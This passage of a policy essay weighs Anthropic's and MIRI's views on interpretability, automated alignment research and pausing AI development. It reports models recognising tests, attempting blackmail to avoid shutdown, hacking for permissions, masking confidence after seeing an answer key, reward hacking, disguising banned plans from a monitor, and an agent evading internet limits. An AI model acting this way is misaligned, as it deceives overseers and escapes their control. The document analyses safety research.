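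Nanda's change of mind affects Amodei's forecast less than it might seem to, because the forecast requires reliable diagnosis, not the full understanding that Nanda gave up on. A doctor can use an MRI to find a tumour without being able to say why it grew. But Nanda also gave up on robust guarantees. He now aims to raise confidence with a mixture of methods, which is a more modest goal than a scan that reliably finds problems in very advanced AI.

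### What researchers could read in 2026

By 2026, companies were using these tools on models they were about to release. The results appear in system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model. Astral Codex Ten goes through the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability surprised Anthropic.

Anthropic's researchers used a probe to detect when the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, which happened between 8% and 17% of the time. When they suppressed that pattern, some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, such as going along with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Nobody knows how much of the model's awareness the suppression removed, so it is unclear how much of the remaining good behaviour was due to the model recognising the tests. The researchers also made the tests less obvious, which did not require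 interpretability.

A newer method uses an activation verbalizer, an AI trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. In one test, Mythos Preview came across the answer key by accident. The verbalizer's description included the idea that an overly confident answer would "look suspicious", and the model gave the right answer with low confidence. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a modest, correct reply. However, the verbalizer is also a black box, it may guess when it has no good answer, and it may miss kinds of misconduct absent from its training.

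*Verbalizable Representations* introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It identifies words that a model is inclined to say, now or later, even if it never says them. At each layer (one stage in the model's chain of calculations), researchers measure how a slight change in the activations would alter the model's later output. They average this over 1,000 passages of text, because a single passage can mislead. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, for example, "enemy" makes "France" more likely, but the two ideas have no general connection. The averages form a grid of numbers, *J*, and the reading is:

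word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, norm rescales the result, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the most probable tokens.

The researchers changed these words to check that they play a part in the model's reasoning. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appears in the reading, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

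The researchers then applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. The model could have blackmailed him but did not in any of 180 attempts. But early in the text, before the model had written anything, the lens reading included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it tried blackmail in 13 of 180.

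In 93% of attempts, the model still declined, usually reasoning that blackmail is wrong. But the ordinary test gave a blackmail rate of zero, so a company that relied on it would have missed the problem. For Amodei's purposes, this is one of the best results so far, because interpretability revealed something about a commercial model that its behaviour had not shown.

The lens also revealed traces of the planted fault. Even when users asked the model from the 2025 experiment a neutral question such as 17 times 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the reading. They never appeared for a comparison model without the fault, and an older version of the technique revealed neither word. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An investigator without that knowledge would have seen them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

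The results were less encouraging for the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to answer, and safety training reduced them but did not remove them. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the fault at any stage of training, so a scan of ordinary conversation would have missed it, as tests of the model's behaviour in chat did.

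Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens can read hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. Researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Claude had practised writing Spanish so much that it could do so without the processing that the lens reads. The paper acknowledges that the lens might miss well-practised misconduct in the same way.

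*Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei still said researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Olson uses the remark against him, arguing that he wants to build systems that are becoming difficult to steer while admitting how little anyone can see of them. Interpretability has progressed since April 2025, but none of these results measures what share of a model's faults the tools would catch, which is what the 2027 goal requires.

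Amodei had also hoped that interpretability would provide evidence to persuade sceptics. In 2025, he thought it was the most likely source of "smoking gun" proof that AI was dangerous, and that such proof might make a slowdown barely possible. When he did call for a slowdown, he cited developments visible without looking inside a model.

### Alchemy and the difficulty of repair

In "An Alchemy, Not a Science", the eleventh chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment researchers have recipes, hunches and optimism, but not the theory a mature science would have to tell them which plans will work. Alchemists did careful work and made real discoveries, but without a theory of the elements they had no way to know that their furnaces would never turn lead into gold.

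Some of the findings from 2026 fit this description. Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing these features made the model even more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognise that an action was risky and that it should hold back. The researchers also found that positive emotions tended to make misconduct more likely, apparently because a model that was excited about its plan worried less about the consequences.

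Interpretability researchers would not have been surprised so often if they had a good theory. But careful experiments exposed their errors, and people could still study and change the model in question. Alchemists became chemists by weighing and measuring, with many mistakes, long before anyone understood atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the alchemists had centuries to do this, and that their failures did not kill everyone.

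The other objection that Kraus reported, that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it, applies even to a perfect scanner. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of developers who want a model that never uses the concept "cat". During training, they penalise the model whenever a probe detects the "cat" direction in its activations. But training still rewards the model for predicting text, and the concept helps with that, so training can move "cat" to a different direction that the probe doesn't detect.

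Suppressing the concept after training avoids this but causes other damage. The model can reach much the same idea through related concepts, and blocking those harms everything else that depends on them. By the time the model has mostly lost the idea of a cat, it may be useless for other work. A bad goal is likely to be harder to remove than a concept, because it may depend on many concepts that the model also needs for good purposes.

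One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* counts against the claim that researchers can see problems but can't do anything about them. If a model reasons partly through words it might say, training it to say different things should change how it reasons. To test this, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model only on its answer.

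Afterwards, the model behaved more honestly on tasks where nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the reading. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. This is closer to science than to alchemy, since an account of how the model works led to a correct prediction. However, the intervention improved the model's conduct in general and did not find and remove a specific hidden goal.

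### Training against the detector

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued against the most obvious use of a detector, which is to penalise a model whenever the detector finds something bad. Such training partly rewards better thoughts and partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so the detector becomes less effective as training continues.

The effect can be large even if most repairs are genuine. Suppose a detector finds 18 faulty models, and developers retrain each one until it passes. If the retraining is five times as likely to remove a fault as to hide it, they end up with 15 sound models and 3 whose faults the detector no longer detects.

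Amodei agrees. In the eighth footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he says interpretability should work like a test set, the examples that machine learning researchers keep out of training so they can check what a model has learned. Methods such as training on people's preferences would shape the model, and interpretability would independently check the result. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools show. He also thinks they should avoid using the results too many times to adjust one training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training, though much more slowly than training on them directly would.

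The rule is sound, but it will be hard to keep. A company whose new model fails the scan shortly before release will want to change something and scan again, and each repetition weakens the test slightly. The rule also doesn't cover all the training that could affect the readings. The honesty training described above changed what the lens showed without ever rewarding the model for those readings. After such training, "honest" in a reading is weaker evidence than it was before, although the researchers' suppression test indicates that the word was still connected to the model's behavior.

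### The remaining disagreement

Amodei and Yudkowsky therefore agree that developers should not train a model to satisfy the detector, and neither side thinks current tools can read most of a model. They still disagree about how useful a good scan would be. A held-out test can only screen out bad models, so its usefulness depends on how often training produces a sound one.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. They assume that the detector never raises a false alarm and that developers keep training new models until one passes.

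| Share of training runs that produce a sound model | Share of faulty models the detector misses | Chance that a model which passes is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

The detector is the same in the first three rows. If most training runs go well, as Amodei expects with enough care, a detector that misses one faulty model in ten makes a good situation much safer. If hardly any go well, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect with superintelligence, developers who keep trying until a model passes will mostly select one whose faults the detector misses. In that case, even if the detector missed only one faulty model in a thousand, a model that passed would have no better than an even chance of being sound.

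Amodei could reply that developers would learn from each failed scan why training went wrong and change their methods, so the share of sound models would rise. This is the best argument for pacing, because such learning takes time. In November, Amodei listed "how well we can look inside" a model among the things that decide whether people lose control of it, along with how carefully developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. But each time developers learn from a scan, they use it in a way that his footnote warns about, so they would need new detectors as well as better training.

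The detectors would also have to work on models much more capable than the ones researchers have tested them on. The J-lens uses single tokens from a model's vocabulary to describe its representations, and it already misses many concepts that take several words to express. A superintelligence might use concepts that people have no words for. Anthropic already needs AI systems to label features because there are too many for people to check, and researchers would probably rely on them more to interpret a more capable model.

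## Can AI models do the safety research?

Anthropic already uses AI to label the features its researchers find, and lab leaders hope to hand over far more of the safety research. Models speed up AI development by writing code and running experiments, which is also largely what alignment research consists of. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help to build their successors could speed up alignment researchers as much as they speed up AI development. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that exciting research directions in alignment far outnumber the people available to work on them.

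The comparison holds only if people can judge the quality of alignment research about as easily as they can judge a program's speed. They can do this for some alignment problems, and the results on those are already impressive.

### The research loop

In automated research, a model proposes a method and runs the experiment. A person or another model then judges the result, which feeds into the next proposal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describe such a loop in detail. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to overcome them. One round went like this:

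1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research, which other agents have compiled, and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It picks a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result, so that it can't change its story afterwards.
3. A monitor, which is also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that breaks the rules, for example by training on test questions.
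4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents worked to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A poor result on one test lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

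People have to trust AI at several points in the loop. The agent chooses the training data, so it could cheat or train something unwanted into the model. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun, so a copy of the same model, Opus 4.8, checked the code. If Opus 4.8 had a hidden aim, the copy would probably share it. In further behavioural tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both provoked the model and judged its replies.

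The researchers reduced the need for trust by choosing the tests themselves and keeping one test per fault out of the agents' reach. They also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had rerun the same training, hoping to score higher by chance. Eight had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. Only one cheat reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

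Anthropic's confidence that it caught most of the cheating depends on the agents' habit of writing down what they are doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

### Ten faults with a score

The agents found a method that worked for all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the original model on tests the agents never saw, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They did not carry over when the agents had only one test to work with.

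The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check was coarse. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Because that test had only 200 questions, drops of this size could be due to chance, so the check allowed them.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could try about 150 methods per fault and report the best, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

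A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%. The human figure is the average of six proposals. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best of those proposals, which is a much smaller lead.

Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not help either. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This may be because the agents were mostly refining known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. The experiment shows that agents can tune existing methods quickly and for roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour Anthropic paid its human researchers.

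In an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents had more freedom to choose their method. They looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

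### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents perform without a score to measure their progress. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten faults. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

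The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and stopped with more than half of the credit unspent.

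The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted either paper in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so in this case AI was better at recognising poor research than at improving it.

The study covered just two questions, and only one was about how models behave (the other concerned a model for data in tables). The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Opus 4.8 could work for days on both kinds of task, but on the open questions it lacked the judgement to see when an approach had failed and start again.

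### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic describes a similar divide in its own work. In the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but they say people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

They also tried to measure how fast that advantage is shrinking. They found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

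In September, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level AL4, at which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No part of the work had reached AL5.

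The same release reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

### Who can check the answer?

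MIRI's objection is about problems whose solutions can't be scored. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, and that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust.

If a model proposes a way to keep a superintelligence honest, tests on weaker models may not settle whether it works, so researchers would have to judge the model's argument for it. A model with bad goals could persuade them to accept a method that does not work, and even a model with good goals could make a mistake that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who similarly argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors through.

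The dispute between MIRI and Anthropic is some evidence that people would struggle to judge an AI's solution to alignment. Both employ people who have thought about alignment for years, and they can't agree on whether existing techniques would work on a much stronger model. If an AI offered a complete solution, the same people would have to judge it, and they would probably disagree about that too.

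The labs can reply that a research project breaks down into smaller claims, many of which people can check without knowing how to solve the whole problem. In the experiment on ten faults, people could check whether the code matched the agent's description, whether the improvement appeared on a hidden test, and whether it persisted on a larger model. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, would decide whether a fix worked. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

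This is a good answer for the faults people know about, but it doesn't show whether there are others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, and that these could become dangerous in a stronger model. They also say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

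AI could also help find the missing faults. Discovering that a model lies in some unusual situation may take a long search, but once an agent has found an example, a person can confirm it in minutes. Many agents searching for faults would therefore be useful even if nobody fully trusted them. When they stopped finding any, though, people would have to decide whether the model was sound or the agents had missed something, perhaps on purpose.

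MIRI's other claim, that a model able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, assumes that one model has to solve the whole problem. Anthropic is exploring an alternative in which each model helps align a slightly stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

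The result is promising, but it's a weak test of the plan. The agent was trying to improve scores on the same kind of behavioural audit that the researchers had kept as an independent check in the main experiment. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, the model it was training, scoring 156 to 158 on an index of general capability. If every step were this small, the plan would need many steps, and at some point a model would have to align the first successor that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from weaker models to fail at that point.

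### Less time to use the help

The automation that helps alignment researchers also brings the dangerous models closer. METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its main figure. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

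Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warning that its index measures easy-to-verify tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Agents also do their best alignment research on tasks that are easy to verify, so neither finding is much evidence about work that is harder to verify.

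The speed-up leaves less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next. Alignment research would have to speed up at least as much to keep pace, and there is reason to doubt that it will. Favaro and Clark mention Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share people do + share AI does / AI's speed-up)

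Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and can do 90% of the work of making models more capable, but only 60% of alignment work, because people have to judge more of the results. These shares are invented. Capability research then goes about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research about 2.2 times as fast. If each would have taken four more years without AI, a dangerous model would arrive in about 9 months and the alignment research would be ready in about 22.

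Chen and colleagues expect something like this. Their methods took half an hour to test, but harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and they propose ways to measure the difference.

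Both camps now treat running out of time as a serious danger. Long before there were chatbots to study, Yudkowsky based his case on AI improving itself. Favaro and Clark write that if models build the next generation, today's occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people can no longer control the result. They also describe a better outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to stop if they can't. They say they are least certain about which outcome would happen, and that people may be unable to build the tools to find out in time.

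## Can development be stopped?

Stopping or slowing work on stronger AI models would give people more time to study the models. Whether that can happen depends mostly on companies and governments, so evidence about how models behave won't settle the question. Amodei and MIRI describe the race between companies, and between the United States and China, in much the same way. Amodei concludes that a halt isn't achievable, while MIRI has drafted a treaty to bring one about.

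### Why Amodei thinks nobody can stop it

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He meant that people can choose the order in which they build things, how they use them and how they introduce them. In a footnote, he compared slowing AI down to stopping a freight train.

Amodei gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. This argument starts from the view he shares with MIRI that AI models are grown rather than designed. Growing a model takes a well-known training method, a lot of text and a great many chips, so a rival can repeat the work soon afterwards, whereas designing a mind would take rare knowledge that a company might manage to keep secret. He therefore expects others to continue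 if one company stops, and authoritarian countries to continue if every company in democratic countries stops.

His argument is strongest when applied to a single company stopping alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stopped, another would reach the same point three months later. If the second-place company stopped, the most advanced models might not be delayed at all.

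The case is less clear for a whole country. Amodei thinks US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But that is how long China would need to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, and going further might take much longer. A follower can learn from the leader's models, for example by training on their answers, but would have no newer models to learn from once the leader stopped. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when it comes to whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

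None of this rules out everyone stopping together. At a concert, people may stand because those in front of them are standing. Nobody who sits down alone gets a better view, but if the whole audience sat down, everyone could see. Many AI developers are in a similar position. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him. If most of his rivals reason the same way, each of them is right that the others would continue, partly because they all believe it.

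### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI does not ask one company or one country to stop alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's full draft treaty and largely agree with Amodei about partial halts. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

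They therefore propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead and nearly every other country would join. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, with those two countries as its first members, which they propose to keep small so that it can change the rules quickly.

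The main rule concerns how much arithmetic is used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Developers who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

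People could go on using today's AI, but the limits for new models are low. Two models that anyone can already download would exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

If an AI chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a thousand chips would reach the upper limit in about 12 days, and a hundred would reach it in just under four months. Ten chips would reach the lower limit in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues stress that frontier development takes thousands of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. But to enforce limits this low, inspectors would also have to find groups of a hundred chips, which fit in one room.

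The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that was too high could be disastrous. Training methods also improve, so a fixed limit on computation would gradually become ineffective. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit would achieve as much after four years as a run 81 times larger does today.

The agreement would therefore also ban research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence, and on anything that would make the agreement impossible to check. One example is a method for training strong models on ordinary computers, because inspectors could then learn very little from counting AI chips. The restrictions are meant to be narrow and to leave other AI research alone.

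### Checking that everybody complies

The United States and China would not trust each other, so Scher and colleagues want each to be able to check the other's compliance independently. The coalition would have three jobs.

Enforcing a halt would first require locating the AI chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports from owners, data on electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Enforcers would then track new chips, which is easier because only a few companies can make them. Finally, they would monitor how the chips are used, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

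Research is harder to detect than a large training run, because developing a better algorithm may not take much electricity. The proposal includes interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article about Amodei's proposals, mentions a precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. A secret research group is similarly hard to detect, while a large training run is more like a test in the atmosphere.

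MIRI's two kinds of restriction support each other, which makes the research problem less serious than the comparison suggests. Someone who secretly discovered a better algorithm would still need chips to train a large model. But each discovery would reduce the number needed, and inspectors might not know by how much.

If a country broke the rules, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". Disruption could mean sabotage or force against a government that believed its security depended on the project. MIRI's answer to Amodei's objection about enforcement therefore depends on the two strongest countries being willing to take serious risks to uphold the agreement.

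Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has other drawbacks. People would lose benefits that stronger AI might have brought, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement also creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though Scher and colleagues think the present course creates more.

### When the halt would end

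The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which the authors think could take decades.

MIRI's own arguments make this condition hard to apply. If people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, the Executive Council couldn't either. It might keep the halt in place after somebody had found a good solution, or end it because of a bad one. MIRI could reply that people who are not racing have decades to develop and debate the theory, and that mathematicians and physicists often settle over decades what they could not settle in a year. That is a reasonable hope, but it requires people's judgement to improve during the halt, in addition to having time to finish known work.

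The halt would also have to start in time. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but warned that new abilities or methods could weaken it. They wanted development to stop before AI could automate AI research. A year later, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Existing models can work on better algorithms without a large training run, and The New Indian Express points out that a data centre whose models are building their successors looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would therefore need to know what people were asking the models to do.

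### Why rivals might or might not agree

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They present the agreement as a goal and describe stages by which governments could reach it.

A simplified game shows what would have to change. Two rival countries each choose to race or to stop. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the expected gain from winning or losing is zero. If either races, both also face the same expected loss from a possible catastrophe. The table gives one country's results for two sizes of that loss.

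| Expected loss from catastrophe | Both stop | It races, the rival stops | It stops, the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −5 |
| 15 | 0 | −5 | −25 | −15 |

When the expected loss is 5, each country does better to race whatever its rival does. Both race and end up with −5 each, though both would have preferred to stop together. Inspections don't help, because a country that knew its rival had stopped would still want to race. When the expected loss is 15, a country does better to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. Each country then needs only assurance that the other has stopped, which inspections could provide.

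MIRI designed its agreement for the second row, while Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI describes the first. The rows differ in how much leaders fear catastrophe compared with how much they want to win.

The New Indian Express describes a fuller model of the same kind, in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It adds a case in which the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to overtake it. The article places Amodei's September essay in that case, because he asks the United States to slow down and to deny China the chips it would need to catch up. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the country behind from sprinting, but a chip shortage does not. Two-player models leave out much of real politics, including chip sellers, but this result agrees with the simpler table.

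The size of the prize matters as much as the expected loss. If the prize in the table were 100 instead of 10, an expected loss of 15 would be far too small to make stopping attractive. Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

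Governments have also taken small steps the other way. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and the White House persuaded leading US companies to sign an accord on regulating themselves. Neither step limits what anyone may train. Soares complains that the labs play down the danger. If he is right, they make a treaty less likely, because officials who rely on them to judge the risk would place themselves nearer the first row of the table than the facts justify.

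### How far the companies have moved

In January 2026, Amodei's main legal remedy for loss of control over AI was transparency laws. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would make companies disclose information that legislators could use to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that he also expected powerful AI in one or two years, leaving governments too little time to proceed in stages.

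Anthropic then loosened its own rules. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, took effect in February. The company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI had taken a similar step in 2025, updating its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

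Rodriguez explains that companies write such clauses because every week they hold back, they risk losing customers, investors and their best researchers to rivals that release something better. So nobody wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer.

By June, Amodei himself was complaining about how slowly politics moves. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

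The first real pauses came in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described a two-week pause in training (Kahn, 2026) and also held back its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests on Astra. Rodriguez calls this expensive and admirable, but adds that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. In September, the company announced a broader pause on work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

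For several weeks that summer, Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and some of its riskier training. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who reviewed MIRI's book, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

### Amodei's September plan

The slowdown that Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, would not halt training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

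1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

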